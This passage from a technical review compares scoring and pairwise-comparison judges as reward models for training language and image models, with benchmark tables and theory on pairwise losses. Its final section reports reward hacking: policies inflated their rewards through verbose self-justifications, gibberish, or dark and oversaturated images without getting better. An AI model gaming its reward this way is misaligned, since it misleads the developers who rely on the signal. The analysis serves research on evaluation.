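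The largest reported gain, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rise in average from 40.1% to 64.8%, calls for more caution because a judge that guessed would average about 50% under half credit. The untrained model probably often failed to give a readable score. In Whitehouse and colleagues' test, the same untrained model reached the equivalent of 55.5% on PPE Correctness, slightly above its 54.9% after IRPM training. Much of the 25-point gain may therefore come from learning the format, although the prompts differ, so the comparison does not show that training was useless. The gain for Qwen3-8B, from 69.0% to 74.9%, is more credible.

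None of these rewards fixes the level of the scores, since adding one point to all six scores in the example would leave every reward unchanged. The judge learns from the labels how to order answers to the same prompt. What a 7 means must come from the starting model and from the scale in the judge's instructions, which defines 6 to 8 as good and 8 to 10 as excellent. Song and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, but their benchmarks only test whether the better of two answers to one prompt scores higher.

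### CE-RM: one set of criteria for all answers

A judge that sees each answer alone may apply a different standard each time. J1's scoring judge, for instance, works out its criteria after reading the answer. Prometheus 2 avoids this because the user supplies the rubric. In *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes its own criteria from the prompt alone, then uses them to score every answer to that prompt.

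They first tried this without training, using Alibaba's large general model Qwen3-Max. The table shows its accuracy in percent on three benchmarks with two, four and six answers per prompt.

| Criteria | RewardBench (two) | RewardBench 2 (four) | RM-Bench (six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None requested | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Written separately for each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Written once for each prompt | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

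Using shared criteria instead of separate ones improved results by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues infer that the benefit grows with the number of answers. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject, and RewardBench leaves little room for improvement.

The trained judge, CE-RM-4B, has only four billion parameters. It gives each answer a sub-score on every criterion, then an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Criteria written in advance can miss an unexpected fault, so the judge may adjust the score for something they do not cover.

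Hu and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. It first learned to write criteria and evaluations by imitating about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max, then underwent reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate both answers twice. If the preferred answer gets 8 and 6.5 under one set and the rejected answer gets 7 and 5, the preferred answer wins three of the four possible comparisons, so the criteria earn a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 8 earns 1 because its score is higher than both of the rejected answer's scores, while the one that gave 6.5 earns 0.5 because its score is higher only than the 5. Criteria that lead to the wrong order therefore lose reward, even though nobody has labelled any criteria as good or bad.

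Reinforcement learning of the criteria added about one point to average accuracy on the three benchmarks, and most of the improvement came from other parts of the training. The starting model averaged 72.8%, which rose to 76.5% after imitation. The final judge averaged 80.0% with criteria from the imitation stage and 81.1% with its own. Reinforcement learning of the criteria also slightly reduced the variance of repeated scores across different sets of criteria, from 0.515 to 0.441.

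The next table compares CE-RM-4B with pairwise judges, which read two answers. RRM and RM-R1, like J1, learned to reason before choosing. The figures are percentages from Hu and colleagues, who ran some of the pairwise judges themselves where published results were missing.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-RM-4B | 89.0 | 79.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
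| CE-RM-4B, mean of four scores | 90.0 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| RRM-7B, comparing | 82.2 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| RM-R1-7B, comparing | 85.2 | 70.2 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| RRM-32B, comparing | 91.2 | 82.8 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| RM-R1-32B, comparing | 91.4 | 79.1 | 59.3 | 68.6 |
| J1 70B, comparing | 93.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 | 60.0 |

CE-RM-4B clearly beats the 7B pairwise judges and competes with much larger ones, but two of the comparisons overstate its advantage. J1's 60.0% on JudgeBench is position-consistent accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy was about 71%, which reduces CE-RM's lead from 14 points to 3. On PPE Correctness, Hu and colleagues measured RRM-32B at 67.9%, while Song and colleagues list 75.3%, taken from published results. With the higher figure, RRM-32B beats a single CE-RM score by more than five points and roughly matches the mean of four CE-RM scores.

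CE-RM-4B's training also makes it hard to attribute the result to the scoring format. Part of the model's ability comes from its strong teacher, Qwen3-Max, which reached 90.6% on RewardBench and 83.0% on RM-Bench with the same procedure. The researchers also kept only the pairs that a small model often got wrong but that Qwen3-Max ordered correctly in every comparison under at least one set of criteria. They did not train a pairwise judge on the same data.

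Shared criteria make scores for one prompt more comparable, but they do not determine the overall level of the scores, because the rewards still depend only on order. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a few answers with reliable human scores to anchor the scale.

### When pairwise losses help, in theory

A developer who already has numerical scores can still choose to train on the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when this leads to better decisions. They compare two ways of fitting a function f to observed rewards, where a and a′ are answers to the same prompt x, with rewards r and r′:

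Pointwise loss: (f(x, a) − r)²

Pairwise loss: [(f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′)]²

The main assumption is that the true average reward has two parts:

r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x)

The score has two parts. The first depends on the answer and must be among the functions the learner can choose from. The second shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, for example by lowering them all when the question is hard. This shift can take any form, and it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt.

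The shift can distort a pointwise fit, as a small example shows. Suppose a scoring function can use only the number of steps an answer explains, and each extra step is worth one point. Two answers to an easy question have 1 and 2 steps and score 8 and 9. Two answers to a hard question have 4 and 5 steps and score 3 and 4. The straight line that best fits all four scores has a slope of −1.4, so it gives the higher score to the answer with fewer steps on both questions. The pairwise loss uses only the differences within each question and recovers the correct slope of 1.

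For a finite set of K candidate functions, Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error in the predicted differences between answers. Without constant factors except the 2, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the bounds are

Pointwise: 2ε + [(F² + FR)/n + v/N] × ln(K/δ)

Pairwise: [F²/n + (v + FR)/N] × ln(K/δ)

Here n is the number of prompts, N is the total number of scored answers, v is the variance of the noise, and F and R are the largest possible sizes of the predictions and the rewards. The term ε is the smallest average squared error any candidate function can achieve. If no candidate can represent the shift, ε stays above zero however much data the learner has. The pairwise bound has no ε term, and it divides FR by N instead of n, so with eight answers per prompt the FR term is eight times smaller.

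The researchers also construct an example to show that the pairwise method can be better, which upper bounds alone do not prove. In this example, as the number of prompts grows, the pairwise method becomes almost certain to find the best answers, while the pointwise method still chooses worse ones.

For linear functions, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise method is always better. The pairwise loss removes the bias from the shift, but it can make the estimate noisier. If there is no shift and the answers to each prompt are nearly alike, the differences between them are almost all noise. Absolute rewards can still reveal what matters, because they allow answers to be compared across prompts. In simulations without a shift, the pointwise method made better choices whenever the data contained any informative pairs. When few pairs were informative, the pairwise method became better as the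 shift grew.

Lee and colleagues also fitted linear scoring functions to a language model's internal representations of answers to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. They tested the functions on 200 other prompts. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, the pairwise method lost significantly less reward through wrong choices for all three reward models. With 512 answers per prompt, the loss was 10% to 24% smaller. Most preference datasets have far fewer answers per prompt.

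The theory therefore favours pairwise losses when scores shift from prompt to prompt in ways the model cannot represent and each prompt has enough clearly different answers. It does not directly cover J1, IRPM or CE-RM. Lee and colleagues analyse squared differences and assume that the learner is given numerical rewards for answers sampled independently from a fixed source. They leave preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss to future work and do not analyse judges that sample a critique before each score.

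The setting is closer to that of Prometheus 2, whose developers turned existing scores into comparisons. In the Feedback Collection, however, the average score is 3 for every prompt, so there is little of the shift between prompts that pairwise losses are best at removing. Human ratings collected prompt by prompt, with harsher scores for some prompts than for others, would be a better test of the benefit.

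## Scores and comparisons as rewards

J1, IRPM and CE-RM are methods for training judges. A trained judge can provide the reward for another model, called the policy, by assessing the policy's answers. Much of the evidence on such rewards comes from models unlike Prometheus 2, either scalar reward models or general models prompted for only a verdict.

### Three uses for a verdict

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the judge assesses them, and a program returns the best one, leaving the policy unchanged. If the judge gives scores, the program returns the answer with the highest score and needs a rule for ties. If the judge compares answers in pairs, the program can either return the answer with the most wins across all pairs or run a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons.

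DPO, which Ye and colleagues used to train Con-J, can also train a policy on its own answers. Developers commonly sample several answers to a prompt, score them, and pair the highest-scoring one (preferred) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected). If all the scores tie, the prompt yields no pair. Comparing two answers yields a pair directly and takes one evaluator call, or two if the developer checks both orders.

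Standard DPO uses only the order within a pair, but developers can still use scores to drop pairs with similar scores, or prompts for which even the best answer is poor. A single comparison doesn't provide enough information to do either. Comparisons can also form cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), and the pairs in a cycle conflict in training. Using only the answers with the most and fewest wins reduces this problem.

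GRPO, which Xu and colleagues adapted to train J4R, can also train a policy. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program turns each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

### Rewards for a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge gives seven of them a 4 and one a 5. The mean is 4.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantages are −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38 for each 4 and 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65 for the 5. The table compares this group with others. A win rate is the share of the other seven answers that an answer beats, with a tie counting as half a win.

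| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Seven 4s and one 5 | −0.38 (seven times) and 2.65 |
| Seven scores of 4.00 and one of 4.01 | −0.38 (seven times) and 2.65 |
| Eight 4s | 0 for every answer |
| Win rates, all eight ranked without ties | 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09, −1.53 |
| Win rates, one winner and seven answers that tie | −0.38 (seven times) and 2.65 |

Eight equal scores give no signal, so the calls to the judge are wasted. If one score differs from seven equal scores, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, and a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of a full point. Either difference gives that score an advantage of 2.65 in magnitude, the largest possible in a group of eight, so a little noise in one score can be enough to produce it.

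A judge that ranks all eight answers gives them evenly spaced rewards, so the set of advantages is the same whether the answers are all excellent, all terrible or nearly identical. If the judge ranked near-identical answers by chance, the policy learns from noise.

GRPO also discards the level of the scores, because it subtracts the group mean. A group with seven 1s and one 2 gets the same advantages as a group with seven 4s and one 5. The level helps only if the developer uses it elsewhere, such as to skip prompts on which every answer is poor. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, which keeps the relative size of the gaps. If the batch has a standard deviation of 1.5, the advantages in the first row shrink to −0.08 and 0.58. This helps little with win rates, since every group ranked without ties has the same spread.

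Comparisons cost more, especially in large groups. The table gives the number of calls to the judge.

| Method | 8 answers | 8 answers, both orders | 24 answers | 24 answers, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer once | 8 | – | 24 | – |
| Compare each with one fixed answer | 8 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 14 | 23 | 46 |
| Compare all pairs | 28 | 56 | 276 | 552 |

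Comparing every answer with one fixed answer takes about as much compute as scoring, but the reward then depends on which answer is fixed. If the fixed answer is better than the whole group, all eight lose and there is no signal. Position bias does less harm here than in other comparisons. If the fixed answer always comes first, a judge that favours the first answer makes it harder for each of the eight to win, rather than favouring some over others.

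### Feedback-writing judges in best-of-N and revision

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten judges, including both Prometheus 2 models and three versions of SFR-Judge, on a benchmark called JETTS. Up to eight models each wrote ten answers to every problem in mathematics, coding or instruction following. One was the greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next piece of text, and the other nine were random samples. The judges picked the best of each model's ten answers, either by comparing all 45 pairs or by scoring each answer from 1 to 5.

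The researchers measured how much a judge helped by

h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

where each term is the average performance of the selected answers, and the oracle always selects the best one. If the greedy answers are right 60% of the time, the oracle reaches 80% and the judge reaches 63%, then h is 3/20, or 0.15. A negative value means that the developer would have done better to use the greedy answer and skip the judge.

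The next table gives each judge's average h in the better of the formats it supports. The last column divides the performance of answers revised with the judge's feedback by the performance the developer could have had without revision. A value below 1 means that the revised answers did worse than the greedy answer or than an answer picked from ten samples.

| Judge | Picking from ten | Revision |
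|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge, 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 |
| Themis, 8B (scoring only) | −0.149 | 0.996 |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | – |

Both Prometheus 2 models chose answers that were better than random picks but worse than the greedy answer. Only the largest SFR-Judge clearly helped. On two sets of mathematics problems, even the best judges could not reliably beat choosing the most common final answer.

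Comparison picked better answers than scoring on almost every dataset. The main weakness of scoring was leniency: the judges often gave a 4 or 5 to a large share of the ten answers, and the most lenient judges consistently rated all ten equally high. Choosing at random among the top scores could then give anything from very poor to nearly ideal results. Zhou and colleagues used whole-number scores. Earlier experiments found that expected scores or averages over several critiques break most ties, so these might have narrowed the gap. Ten scores per answer would take 100 calls, more than the 45 needed for comparison, but four per answer would take 40.

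To test revision, the researchers gave the judge's score and critique to the model that wrote the answer and let it revise up to nine times. The judge then chose among the versions. No judge's feedback made revision worthwhile. With Llama-3.1-8B as the writer, the judges most often chose the original answer. The researchers read more than 100 of the revisions and found feedback that praised wrong solutions for being easy to follow and called for stylistic changes to correct ones. Some of those changes made correct answers wrong.

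The revision test covered only feedback on single answers. Comparative feedback might help more, because it can point to something a better answer did. But a judge's training may not make its feedback reliable in either format. Con-J sometimes chose correctly despite giving a faulty rationale, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that rewarding only the verdict in training reinforces such critiques. Their method also rewards the judge for covering points a human critic would raise. They report higher accuracy on seven benchmarks, but that alone does not show that a policy could use the critiques to improve its answers.

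### Scores as rewards for image models

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose scoring over comparison because scoring needs fewer calls to the judge and cannot depend on the order of the answers. Their nine-billion-parameter judge assesses generated and edited images. It writes a checklist for each case, answers yes or no to each item, summarises the results and gives a score from 0 to 10. They used it to train several image models with groups of 24 images, each of which would need 276 calls instead of 24 if all pairs were compared.

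In a test meant to show that comparisons are unreliable, three general models judged pairs of images in both orders. Swapping the order changed which image the model preferred in 25.5% of pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 44.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 54.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. A model that guessed at random each time would change its preference in 50% of pairs.

None of these models had been trained to judge by comparison, and untrained scoring had a similar problem. When Qwen3.5-9B scored images separately, it gave both images the same score in 40.9% of pairs in one benchmark of generated images and 56.6% in another. Training reduced these ties to 12.2% and 20.7%. On the second benchmark, the trained judge's accuracy was 63.9%, counting each tie as half a point, while the untrained Qwen3.5-9B had reached 64.5% in what appears to have been direct comparison. On the first benchmark, the trained judge led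 by 68.4% to 66.1%. Much of the training therefore seems to have gone into making scores about as accurate as the comparisons the model could already make.

The scores worked as a reward. Training on them with GRPO raised the image generator FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, and the image editor BAGEL from 3.37 to 3.91 on ImgEdit. In a run with another editor, SenseNova-U1.5, the judge matched EditScore, a scoring judge eight times its size (4.52 against 4.51).

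Bai and colleagues also found that their judge kept distinguishing between images as the editor improved. After 300 training steps, the spread of its scores within a group had fallen by 14.9%, compared with 50.5% for EditScore. This matters most when a program divides by the standard deviation of all the scores, as theirs did for several models. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation would hide the difference until scores began to tie. The researchers did not train any image model with comparisons, so their results show that scores can be an effective reward, but not that they are better than comparisons.

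### Win rates as rewards

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, made the opposite choice for image generation, comparing every pair of images in a group and using each image's win rate as its reward. They argue that scoring models give very similar scores to images from the same prompt, and that dividing by the small standard deviation of those scores inflates trivial differences into an "illusory advantage". On their own benchmark of 600 prompts, they report an overall improvement of 5.84%, with larger gains of about 12% in rendering text and in prompts that require logical reasoning.

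Their explanation is incomplete. They point out that win rates vary more within a group than scores do, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 with either reward, unless all the rewards are equal. Win rates can limit the effect of one outlying score, as the example of eight answers shows. Beyond that, they help only if the judge orders similar images more accurately when it sees them together.

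A text experiment makes it possible to separate these effects. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts in groups of eight, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge and three to five rubric items per prompt written by another model. It compared its method with many others, using the same policy, judge and number of training steps. The table shows the results on four benchmarks of open-ended answers, each scored from 0 to 100.

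| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, standard GRPO | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 | 54.77 |
| Scores, no division by the standard deviation | 66.70 | 28.71 | 58.71 | 57.37 | 52.87 |
| Scores turned into ranks | 62.57 | 31.53 | 59.50 | 60.53 | 53.53 |
| Win rates | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 | 61.79 |
| Win rates turned into ranks | 83.08 | 40.93 | 60.36 | 61.58 | 61.49 |
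| MatrixReward with scores | 72.33 | 36.91 | 60.40 | 61.81 | 57.86 |
| MatrixReward with comparisons | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation lowered the average by 1.9 points, which suggests that dividing by a small standard deviation is not the main problem with scores, although that version also changed other parts of the training objective. Turning scores into ranks, which spreads the rewards as evenly as a ranking from comparisons does, did not help either. Using actual comparisons raised the average by seven points, so the benefit seems to come from showing the judge two answers at once rather than from how the rewards are distributed. Comparisons also did better with a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 38.28 with scores and 48.04 with win rates.

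Most of the gain came from two benchmarks. Rewards based on win rates beat rewards based on scores by 19.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.9 on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.4 on WildBench and 1.0 on WritingBench. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge picks the policy's answers over a baseline model's. The same model provided the rewards and judged all four benchmarks. A policy trained on its comparisons may therefore have learned to write answers that this judge picks in comparisons, and the researchers did not check the results with people or another judge.

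The comparing judge also used far more computation. Its 28 comparisons for each group took about eight times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the eight scores, because each prompt contained two answers. With roughly the same computation, the judge could have scored every answer eight times. Averaging eight scores raised IRPM's accuracy by about four points, so a test with equal computation might have given a smaller gap. Such a test would need some randomness in the judge's output, which Shen and colleagues had turned off. Their comparing judge also gave verdicts without written feedback.

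### Comparing answers on each rubric item

The MatrixReward method itself tries to preserve differences that a single overall verdict would hide. It has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers on each rubric item separately. With eight answers and four items, this takes 112 calls, and gives each answer a win rate on each item.
2. A program sets a weight for each item. The weight depends partly on the item's stated importance and partly on the group. It is higher if the item separates the answers well and does not duplicate another item.
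3. From the weighted win rates, the program constructs two imaginary answers. One has the highest value in the group on every item, and the other has the lowest.
4. Each real answer's reward depends on its distance from these two: reward = (distance to worst) / (distance to worst + distance to best).

In one example, the task was to write a poem about a girl who does not give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and these feelings will stay. The rubric items covered whether the answer was an original poem and expressed this contrast, as well as its poetic craft and romantic tone. The strongest of the eight poems was 0.2316 from the imaginary worst poem and 0.0133 from the imaginary best, for a reward of 0.2316 / 0.2449, or 0.95. The weakest received 0.07. After normalisation, their advantages were 1.40 and −1.33. These rewards are still relative, so the best of eight bad poems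 could also receive 0.95.

Comparing each item separately did not help by itself. When the researchers replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the item win rates, the benchmark average fell from 63.02 to 59.83. A single overall comparison of each pair scored 61.79 with about a quarter of the calls. Asking for all the item verdicts in one call per pair scored 62.23 and used 74% fewer tokens than separate calls, so it looks like a better use of computation. The researchers report no error bars, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

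How a program turns comparisons into rewards can matter almost as much as the choice between comparisons and scores. A knockout tournament averaged 57.82, and a method that judged every pair in both orders and based rewards on the final ranking averaged 58.62. The best method based on plain scores, which also used a modified version of GRPO, reached 56.09.

### Reward hacking

A policy under training may raise its reward without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking. Direct evidence of it has to come from training runs. Wang and colleagues observed it with two models that score images. With UnifiedReward, the scores rose steadily while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated. They report that using win rates as rewards substantially reduced the problem, although the model that made the comparisons was neither of the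 two scorers.

The most detailed measurements for text come from *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-32B-Base to do creative writing, mostly in Chinese, with rewards from two sources. One was a scalar reward model, and the other was a judge that reads two answers, writes principles and a critique, and then scores each answer from 0 to 10. A program sets the judge's reward based only on which score is higher.

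To avoid comparing all pairs, the method picks one answer at random from each group as a temporary reference. An answer gets 1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise, and these numbers serve directly as the advantages. The same answer can therefore be rewarded or penalised depending on which reference the method picks. If the reference is the best in the group, nearly every answer gets −1, so the method discards groups with very one-sided results. Because the reference comes from the current policy, it gets better as the policy improves.

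| Reward used in training | In-house writing test | WritingBench | Mean length of answer | Mean length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 2.83 | 8.87 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Comparing judge | 3.84 | 8.29 | 1,292 | 58 |

The policy trained with the scalar model wrote longer answers and added long explanations of how well they met the request. Early in training, some of its answers were gibberish. WritingBench still gave this policy the higher score, which shows that an outside benchmark can fail to detect reward hacking or even score it higher. A separate model trained on human preferences graded the in-house test, and Jia and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with human judgments.

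The advantage was smaller when training began from a model that already wrote well. On the in-house test, the policy trained with the comparing judge scored 3.93 and the other scored 3.69. Human evaluators compared the two policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the one trained with comparisons on 28 prompts and the other on 18, and found no difference on 120. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

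The experiment changed more than the format. The scalar model had learned from about 200,000 preference pairs and wrote no feedback, while the comparing judge had learned from about 10,000 selected pairs. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms. The results show that the policy trained on the scalar model exploited it, but not that the policy would have exploited a judge that wrote feedback before scoring each answer. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparison reduces the reward for verbosity in creative writing, but it too contrasts comparison with scalar models rather than with scoring judges that write feedback.

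Tests on fixed answers suggest the opposite danger. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive or wordy style flipped a judge's preference far more often in direct comparisons than in preferences derived from scores. A policy that adopted such a style could earn more reward from comparisons, though this is an inference, because no policy was trained with the judge in that test. A policy's answers to the same prompt also tend to be similar in style, which leaves fewer differences to sway the judge within a group. But even a small preference for assertiveness could accumulate over hundreds of training steps.

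Accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide to this risk. In the Writing-Zero experiment, the scalar model was more accurate than the comparing judge on all four test sets (64.7% against 57.5% on one creative writing set), yet it produced the worse policy. Even a small error rate can do a lot of damage if the errors all favour something the policy can easily produce, such as a long self-justification. Random errors are harder to exploit because they favour no particular kind of answer.

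A bounded score could limit some kinds of reward hacking. Once every answer in a group has the maximum score, the advantages are all zero and the policy stops learning from that prompt. A comparing judge that rarely declares a tie will keep picking winners after the answers are equally good, possibly on style alone. But with a bounded score, learning also stops if a lenient judge gives top marks too early, as many did in JETTS. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to train the same policy with one feedback-writing judge in both formats, with equal compute for each, and have people read the answers at several stages of training.
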